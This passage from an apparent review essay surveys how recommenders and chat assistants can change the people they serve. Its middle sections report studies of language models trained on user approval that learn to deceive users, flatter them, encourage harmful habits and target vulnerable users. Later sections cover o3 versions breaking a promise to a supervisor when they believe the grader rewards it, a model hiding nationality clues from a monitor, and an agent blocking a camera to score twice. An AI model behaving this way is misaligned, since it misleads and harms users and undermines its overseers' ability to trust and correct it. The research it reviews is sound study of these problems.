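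A platform can also uncover a taste its users already had. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted videos between 1 and 5 a.m. of celebrities urging viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that the campaign revealed how much they liked it, so the system then showed them more.

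In a log, discovering a taste the user already had looks much like a change of taste, because in both cases the user sees something new, responds to it and keeps watching. A shift penalty could therefore lower the recommender's score for learning what someone had always liked.

### Random feeds are not neutral

Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, tested a similar approach on an Indian video platform like TikTok. About 2 million users received random posts, while 6 million kept the personalised feed. Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts (abusive content aimed at minorities) but also spent 35% less time on the platform. In a survey, the most affected users reported spending more time on other apps.

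The random feed also had opposite effects on different people. Those who had seen the least toxic content before went from seeing about 10 toxic posts a month to 13. Across all users, the chance of sharing a toxic post after seeing one rose by 18%, apparently because people sought out what the feed no longer showed them. The survey detected no change in political attitudes, although it could have picked up a difference of 5 percentage points.

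A random feed is also an intervention, because it affects what people see and where they go instead of the feed. Its effects depend on which posts it samples from. *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, the AEA RCT Registry entry for Kalra's experiment, specifies random draws from a set of "candidate" posts, so whoever assembles that set shapes the baseline.

A chronological feed has a similar problem, because turning a recommender off doesn't recreate the feed a person would have had without it. In the X experiment, people who had switched to the algorithm followed different accounts afterwards. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched.

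### Penalties can protect bad preferences

A penalty for shifting users away from their initial preferences treats all changes alike. If a user starts out hating everyone who votes for the other party, a recommender that reduces this hatred is penalized. Four of Stray's five rankings aimed for this kind of change. With the random baseline, the recommender would avoid the penalty only if random posts reduced the hatred by the same amount.

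Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody should want a system that tries to keep people's tastes fixed, and they combine the two baselines as a hedge. Their results still show some of the danger. The penalized reinforcement-learning system scored 6.21 by the tastes users started with and only 5.28 by the tastes they had when they were choosing. It served their former selves better than their present ones. (Which self should judge a change is a question for a later section.)

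The starting point is also somewhat arbitrary. A new user may have spent ten years using other companies' feeds, and a penalty based on initial preferences would protect whatever preferences those feeds had produced.

### Nobody can observe a preference

Every version of the penalty needs an estimate of what people like, which the method infers from their choices. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users and describe engagement as, at best, an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. Carroll and colleagues use "preference" to mean whatever explains a person's choice at that moment, and they too acknowledge that this may miss what the person wants in the long run.

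Different tastes can produce identical choices. If a man clicks on six quiz clips in a row, he may love them, or he may like them only slightly more than everything else in a dull feed. Even unlimited logs may not be enough to determine which is true, so the system has to rely on its choice model. In the simulation, a moderately wrong choice model did little damage, but larger errors gave worse results. A wrong model also predicted people's choices less accurately, which gives designers some warning.

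Carroll and colleagues mention that designers could penalize changes in behavior, which would avoid the need to estimate tastes. But behavior changes whenever the feed does, even if tastes stay the same. A documentary fan whose feed contains only quiz clips will click on them, and the penalty would be the same whether the fan had come to love them or still wanted documentaries.

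## The assistant trained to win its users' approval

Many chat services put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, so users can rate replies directly, whereas a recommender has to infer what people like from what they click on. A company can then train its language model to write replies that earn more approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found in simulations that such training can teach a model to deceive people, or to encourage habits that harm them, when that earns better ratings.

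An AI system can learn to steer people without an explicit human model or a planner. A language model writes replies, users rate some of them, and training makes replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the disapproved ones less likely. If people approve of a comforting falsehood more often than an unwelcome fact, the falsehood becomes more common. Whatever the model learns about people is stored in its weights, where engineers can't easily find or remove it. The system still has an incentive to influence users, because pleasing them raises its score.

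### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. They then repeated four steps:

1. The model talks to a batch of simulated users, whose opening situations come from a set of about 130,000 written by another language model.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The software treats the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
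4. A training method called Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which needs only single ratings and no comparisons between replies, adjusts the model.

They ran this loop in four settings, with conversations of only one or two exchanges.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
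| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political view in the question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. Google Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became significantly more harmful after the same training.

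The advice setting most resembles the merging car because the first reply changes what the user does, which then changes the next rating. In the simulation, users who took the harmful step had a good experience and could then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Because training credited the first reply with those later ratings, training favoured replies that got people to take the step.

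Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for the booking tool to always fail and for harmful choices to turn out well. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same Llama model that the assistant started from, so the training may have exploited that model's quirks, much as a driving planner exploits errors in its model of the driver. No real person rated the replies. The researchers argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users would reward such replies.

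### Two users in a hundred

Most people who ask for help with gambling would probably object to a chatbot that told them to carry on. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in therapy talk into two groups. The "gameable" users approved of encouragement for their harmful habits, and the others approved of honest help. The model also received notes on each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

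An example shows why such a rare group can matter. Suppose ordinary users approve of honest advice 60% of the time and encouragement 10%, while gameable users approve of honest advice 10% and encouragement 90%. If 2% of users are gameable, a model that is honest with everyone gets approval in 59.0% of conversations. A model that encourages everyone gets 11.6%, and one that encourages only the gameable users and is honest with the rest gets 60.6%.

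A company tracking average approval would see a gain of just 1.6 percentage points. But approval among the gameable users rises from 10% to 90%, so training strongly reinforces changes in how the model replies to users who seem gameable.

The notes made these users easy to recognise, so the researchers tried weaker cues, with equal numbers of the two groups:

- They removed the notes and made the opening messages hard to tell apart. The model struggled when it had only one exchange, but had no trouble with two.
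- They gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the user's later replies could reveal the difference. Harmful behavior appeared in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.
- They made favourite colour the only difference, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to treat the two groups differently even faster than it had when the notes called some users gullible.

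The last test suggests that the model learns to use any cue that predicts which replies will earn approval, whether or not the cue is a sign of weakness. In real conversations, signs of loneliness or dependence might be such cues. The 20% error rate probably depends on how common gameable users are. In the example above, a model that couldn't tell the groups apart would gain from encouraging everyone only if more than about 38% of users were gameable.

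### Where the safeguards backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy conversations, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded the problem was under control.

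The tests detected harmful behavior poorly even without the safety examples. Models trained on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the scores showed no difference when only 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable. A general test is unlikely to contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. The researchers suggest inspecting conversations from the training data, which usually only the developer can do.

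The researchers also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In therapy conversations, the judge removed most of the blatantly harmful cases, but the model still learned to produce such cases from the borderline ones that remained.

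In the booking setting, the judge could see that the tool had failed and had been told that hiding such errors was deceptive. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. A traveller would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never suspect that a question about the weather was covering up an error.

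### Approval in deployed assistants

Meta has trained an assistant on approval from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart emoji that users can add to replies from the company's chatbot. They chose it partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. They trained a network to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety.

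The researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so the 28% increase means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell for both versions trained on hearts. The network that predicted hearts sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing.

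People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the most heavily trained version began to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes in every reply.

OpenAI withdrew a model after a similar change to its training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached all users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

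The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because OpenAI released several changes together, it is unclear from this account how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

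Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those results, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured thumbs-up ratings among other things, so a model trained to earn them could be expected to do well. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company has since promised to add one, and to hold back a release over behavioral problems even when the other test results look good.

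### What flattering replies do to people

The best experimental evidence comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. When given 2,000 posts whose writers a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

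They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight turns. The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the non-sycophantic one.

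| Experiment | Felt they were in the right | Willing to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply's style varied | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply's stated source varied | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

People also trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to use that model again. Making the reply sound warmer or more mechanical didn't significantly change the effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them it came from an AI or a person. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view.

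These experiments compare two kinds of advice, so some of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot persuading people that they had been wrong. They also measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether anyone later apologised.

Longer studies have had less clear results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot like ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly varied the mode of communication and the type of conversation, and neither had a significant overall effect on psychosocial outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more, or who trusted it more, did worse. But heavy use wasn't randomly assigned, so people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often. The trial didn't vary how much the chatbot flattered people, so it doesn't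 contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used language models to rate each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to hold false beliefs, hand moral judgements over to the assistant, or let it make personal decisions for them.

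The most common severe risk was false belief, as when the assistant confirms someone's delusion that the government is plotting against them. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

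In most cases the researchers could see only a risk, because a transcript seldom records what someone does next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, sometimes followed by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some sent a message the assistant had drafted and immediately regretted it. The researchers consider these rates lower bounds, since people may not return to tell the assistant what happened. But their classifier also made mistakes, such as flagging some users who demanded that the assistant call them "Master" when it was supposed to flag users who submitted to the assistant's authority.

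In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was lower than average when users had acted or judged against their own values, probably because many of them said they regretted it. A company relying on thumbs-up data would therefore learn of harm only when users notice it.

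Anthropic's own training signal did better than raw ratings but didn't solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited risky replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the answers that scored highest with a preference model, a network trained to predict which replies people would judge helpful, honest and harmless. This didn't change the share of risky replies much.

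In the rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed or different people began leaving ratings. Risks were also more common among users who showed signs of vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. But someone in a crisis asks different questions, so this pattern doesn't show that Claude singles these people out as Williams's models did. A test of targeting would have to compare responses to the same question with and without signs of vulnerability.

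Anthropic notes that the usage studies AI companies publish often address the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations.

### A habit of flattery or a plan to change people

Flattery wins approval immediately, so a model can learn it without looking ahead, and training that counts only immediate results (one of the remedies in the next section) would not prevent it. As with a recommender, the sign of a learned plan to change users' preferences would be replies that give up some approval now to gain more later. None of the studies of deployed assistants tested for this. Meta's chatbot said needless goodbyes because users tended to give hearts at the end of conversations, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep people talking.

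Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, but the training became unstable, and the models were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two exchanges. The researchers call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", which they think better suits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in people's values. Their models mostly took advantage of how the simulated users already rated replies.

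Some of those models wrote about manipulating users when the researchers had them reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. The written reasoning nearly always included the justification that the manipulation was for the user's own good. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate.

A better test changes what the model believes and checks whether its behavior changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automated grader, which scores a model's answers during training, rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They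 trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then got a task that they could complete only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

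The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in harmless choices of coding style. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

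The trend was weaker in some of the coding tests, and the grader in these experiments was a program, not a user. Højmark and colleagues therefore show that training can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about who is scoring it, but they don't show that a chat assistant tries to change the people who rate it. Their method could help test that. Researchers could train one copy of an assistant to believe that only today's rating counts and another to believe that the same user's ratings over the next year count too, then compare how the two copies treat that user.

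## Keeping the system from planning through people's reactions

A courtesy term and a shift penalty both lower a system's reward when it changes people, so the designer has to estimate how much each change matters. The designer can instead give the system no reward for the change. A recommender would still earn reward for suggesting a film that suits someone's tastes, but not for making those tastes easier to suit.

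Engineers can keep a system from planning through people's reactions by giving it a restricted human model, which leaves out some or all of the system's effects on people. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues describe this approach as deliberately giving the system an incorrect causal model.

### Cutting a path out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into two parts. The delicate part is anything that is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. The rest is robust, and designers can reward it in the ordinary way.

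In a recommender's causal diagram, the choice of posts affects clicks by two routes. The direct route exists because people click on posts that suit their existing tastes. The indirect route runs through the user's tastes, which are the delicate variable. Posts change those tastes, and the tastes affect later clicks. An ordinary system is trained on the total effect through both routes. A path-specific objective removes the arrow from posts to tastes, and any indirect route between them, but keeps the direct route from posts to clicks.

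Tastes still affect clicks, so the software needs some value for them. It uses a hypothetical one, the tastes the user would have had if the system had taken a default action:

score(a) = U(a, Z_ā)

Here a is the action being considered, ā is the default action, and Z_ā is the value the delicate variable would have had under the default. Z_ā is the same for every action the system compares, so no action can raise the score by changing it.

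The paper suggests three ways to choose the hypothetical value:

- Simulate a default policy that the designers trust, such as random recommendations, and use the tastes it would produce.
- Apply a simple rule for how tastes develop by themselves.
- Freeze the tastes at their present value.

The simulation is the most principled choice, but it has to be accurate. Beyond a single time step, experiments can't reveal these path-specific effects without further assumptions.

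In the earlier example, a documentary fan came to like quiz clips after 10 sessions of them, and each later session earned 8 points instead of 3. If the software freezes the fan's tastes when it plans, it scores every future session of clips at 3 and every session of documentaries at 5, so switching to clips never raises the predicted total. Freezing also doesn't require the designer to choose the size of a penalty. If the fan comes to like clips because of a friend, the software updates the frozen value and recommends clips, whereas a penalty tied to the fan's initial tastes would discourage that recommendation.

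The same idea appears in research on shutting down AI systems. *Human Control* (2023) describes *causal indifference*, a 2016 proposal in which an agent prepares both for a human who orders a shutdown and for one who doesn't. The agent plans as if its actions can't affect whether the human gives the order, so it has no incentive to talk the human out of it.

### The person on the path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's main example is an agent that scores points by reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, which runs beside a river. The agent has three possible actions:

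| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point, and the run ends | 1 point, and the run ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the run ends |
| Barge | The person falls into the river; 0 points | – |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10 points. The restricted agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. In that calculation, barging leaves the short way blocked and worth nothing, so the agent goes the long way and earns 1 point.

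A designer could get the same result by subtracting 11 points for barging, which would leave the ordinary agent with −1. But that requires knowing in advance that barging is the problem and how bad it is. Restricting the agent requires knowing only that the person's position is delicate.

The researchers then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person into the water by accident. When that happens, the software updates the person's position and the agent takes the short route, which is now open. This raises the average score to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to the actual state of the world. However, the objective gives the agent no reason to avoid bumping into the person or to help them out of the water.

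### Incentives that short-sighted training fails to hide

A simpler way to keep a system from changing people for later gain is to train it only on immediate results. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if a learner would not pick it up even with unlimited training. They found that training only on immediate results often hides an incentive, but that changing another part of the training can reveal it.

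One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point at the next step, so a learner trained only on the current reward should defect. Defection is the desired result in this test because cooperating stands for giving something up now to create better conditions later, as a recommender would by reshaping its users' tastes. Ordinary short-sighted learners passed, almost never settling on cooperation.

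The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner is still short-sighted, but one that always cooperates scores 0 at every step and one that always defects scores −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. With large populations, learners often failed the test, even though the researchers had not changed the reward.

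Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one faces the conditions another has left. Suppose a cooperator and a defector swap places after every step. The cooperator always acts after a defection and scores −1, while the defector acts after a cooperation and scores 0.5, so the outer loop copies the defector. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached as much as 20% with only 10 learners and selection after every step.

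Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can also reveal the incentive without an outer loop. The researchers tested it this way, with no weight on future rewards, and in three of five runs the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that usually repeats its last move mostly gets 0 for cooperating twice in a row and −0.5 for defecting twice in a row, so cooperation can look at least as good as defection.

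In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Context swapping did not work there. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test for their 2022 paper, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in interests, but later it made the recommender more accurate and the drift ended up larger.

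### Outer loops on real platforms

A company that compares versions of a recommender over months and keeps the most successful also runs an outer loop. *Scheming AIs* (2023) cautions that such loops may shape a system much less than the training inside them, because they make far fewer and coarser adjustments than training that updates every weight directly.

Routine retraining could have a stronger effect. In an appendix to their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks whichever item has the highest predicted long-term result, such as viewing time over a whole session. The recommender doesn't plan ahead, and the company retrains its predictor on new logs. They show that repeated retraining can make such a system behave the same way as one trained by reinforcement learning over the full period.

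Suppose the predictor estimates viewing over the next 100 sessions, and the first version of the recommender shows quiz clips only to people who already like them. The logs include a few other users who have watched nine sessions of clips. These users watch much more after a tenth, so the next version shows a tenth session to anyone who has had nine. After another round of retraining, the predictor also gives the ninth session a high estimate, because it now leads to the tenth. After ten rounds, the recommender shows clips to documentary fans from the start.

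This argument depends on accurate predictions and a stable audience, and real platforms also filter and reorder what the predictor selects. But companies use long-term measures too. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that short-sighted optimisation is often the norm in the field, but that Spotify saw a substantial impact when it optimised one part of its recommender for outcomes over months.

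### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

A system trained only on immediate results may be less useful, because the benefits of many good actions come later. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have an overseer rate how useful each action looks for the future. The system receives this rating plus its immediate reward at each step, and training gives the step no credit for anything that happens afterwards.

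In one of their tests, a language model handles loan applications in two steps. It first rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality, then decides from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide clues to the applicant's nationality in its rewritten text. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone to make its decision. MONA did not reward the rewriting step for the later decision, and the decisions no longer depended on nationality. The model scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

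The trick returned when the researchers based the approval on outcomes. They had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each rewrite and used the result as the rating. The model being trained soon learned to influence the frozen copy through tone. For a recommender, this suggests that an overseer should judge whether a suggestion looks good for the user rather than whether similar suggestions led to more viewing.

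In another test, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compares the original team's published results with a version in which a trained classifier replaces the perfect overseer:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
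|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat. This agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Most of Heath's results also come from single runs, but they do show that MONA's usefulness depends heavily on the overseer. Heath sees the same difficulty for recommenders, where the overseer's approval would have to capture what is really valuable to a user.

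The system can also influence its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make its current action look good to whoever rates it. They also acknowledge that the method can't prevent sycophancy.

Shortening the planning horizon can strengthen some incentives to influence people. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes trust later, and a recommender with a short horizon doesn't account for the lost trust. According to Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also have an incentive to make people dependent on the service, so no single horizon removes every incentive to influence them.

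### A car that may not count on braking

Shortening the planning horizon does little to stop a merging car from planning through another driver's reaction, because that driver reacts within a second or two and the car has to look at least that far ahead to drive safely. It works better to predict the other driver's behavior without taking into account the action the car is considering. If the default action is to stay in the lane, the software predicts what the driver behind the gap will do as if the car were staying there, even while it evaluates a merge.

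In the merge example, this sets p to 0, so merging scores −100 and the car waits. If the actual probability that the driver would have braked was 0.98, the car gives up an average gain of 2.9 points by waiting. The driver avoids an average braking loss of about the same size, and nobody runs the 2% risk of a crash.

This is the non-reactive prediction that earlier planners used for lack of a better one, and in dense traffic it can leave the car stuck, as in the freezing robot problem. The car can still use a gap that would open anyway. If the driver is already slowing for an exit, the default forecast includes the braking, and merging is worth 5 points.

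Mustafa and colleagues show both sides of the trade-off in simulated merges. A planner that ignored its own influence was too cautious. When an approaching vehicle didn't cooperate, two other planners overestimated the chance that it would yield and collided with it. Their own planner probed the other vehicle's willingness to yield, which a full restriction would rule out, and completed the merge.

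Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for self-driving cars, rejects the full restriction. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) explains that under one RSS rule, a car should not wait forever for a gap that requires no reaction from anyone. The creators of RSS say that never affecting other road users is a "valid, but not useful" interpretation of careful driving, because it would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

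### Counting on others only where the rules require it

A partial restriction could let the planner assume that another driver will yield, but only where the car has the right of way. At a junction where the car has the right of way, for example, the planner could assume that a driver on the side road will wait. In the merge example, the driver behind has the right of way, so the planner would keep p at 0 until that driver made room.

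Under this restriction, the planner relies on a rule about what people owe each other instead of a prediction of what they will do, and people break rules. With the payoffs from the merge example, if a driver who is supposed to yield does so only 90% of the time, a car that assumes full compliance loses 5.5 points per attempt on average. The original RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), therefore includes the principle that right of way is "given, not taken". In its example, a car with a green light must still brake for another car that is stuck in the junction. The planner can initially assume that others will yield, but must drop that assumption when the car detects that they aren't yielding.

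In two papers, a vehicle can ask another for the right of way. *A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) divides the road space to which a vehicle has the right of way into forbidden areas, which it can't give up, and negotiable areas, which it can. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) applies a similar division to junctions without signals. A vehicle in the negotiable area may request the right of way, but receives it only if the owner accepts.

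The junction paper calculates how far the two areas extend in front of the vehicle with priority:

distance = v_A·ρ + v_A²/(2a) − v_B²/(2b)

Here v_A is that vehicle's speed, ρ its reaction time and a its gentlest braking, while v_B is the other vehicle's speed and b its hardest braking. If the first vehicle moves at 10 metres per second, reacts in one second and brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, and the other moves at 5 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the distance is about 33 metres. Calculating it requires speeds and braking limits but no model of what the driver wants.

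A request is still an attempt to influence the other driver, though the driver can refuse it. The restriction also has a gap in situations where no clear rule applies. According to the lane-change paper, most human drivers in those situations treat a piece of road as belonging to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. A planner that may count on others yielding once it has the right of way would therefore gain by edging forward to claim it, much like the influence-aware cars that inched into junctions.

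### Effects that nobody rewarded

All these restrictions remove a reason for the system to change people, but its actions still affect them. In the 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues therefore add that, for safety, the delicate variable must be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

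Their recommender simulation does not meet this condition. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time, but none stopped the drift. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by repeating the same topics.

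The researchers suggest a worse case, in which the posts that best suit someone's current views would also happen to radicalise them. A restricted recommender would show those posts because they suit the person now. The result could be as harmful as if the system had planned it, and the restricted model would not predict it because it contains no link between the posts and the person's views.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because people already hold them against pressure from many directions. The experiment on X described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since switching people to the algorithmic feed changed their opinions on policy, with no evidence that anyone intended it to. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that stability is hard to prove, although a single bad outcome can show that a system is unstable. Partly for this reason,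 Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of an influence incentive also covers side effects.

A restricted car can cause accidental harm in the same way. Suppose drifting towards the line gives the car's sensors a better view, worth 0.1 points, but one driver in 100 is startled and swerves, losing 30 points. The average loss to drivers is 0.3 points, three times the car's gain. But the driver never swerves in the restricted forecast, so the car drifts every time. Adding a courtesy term wouldn't help, because the forecast contains no swerve to penalize.

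The designer could keep two human models, using the restricted one to calculate what the car gains and a reactive one to calculate what other people lose. The car would then score the drift at 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 and stay where it was. It would still wait in the merge example, since it could count the driver's braking as a harm but not as a benefit. Using two models also means the designer must again predict people's reactions and decide how heavily to penalize them, which the restriction was meant to avoid.

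## Rewarding a machine for leaving people more options

A designer who can't estimate how much a driver loses by braking can instead count what the driver can still do. Empowerment, an objective based on this count, measures how much a person's choices can affect what happens next, so a machine can try to increase it without knowing what the person wants.

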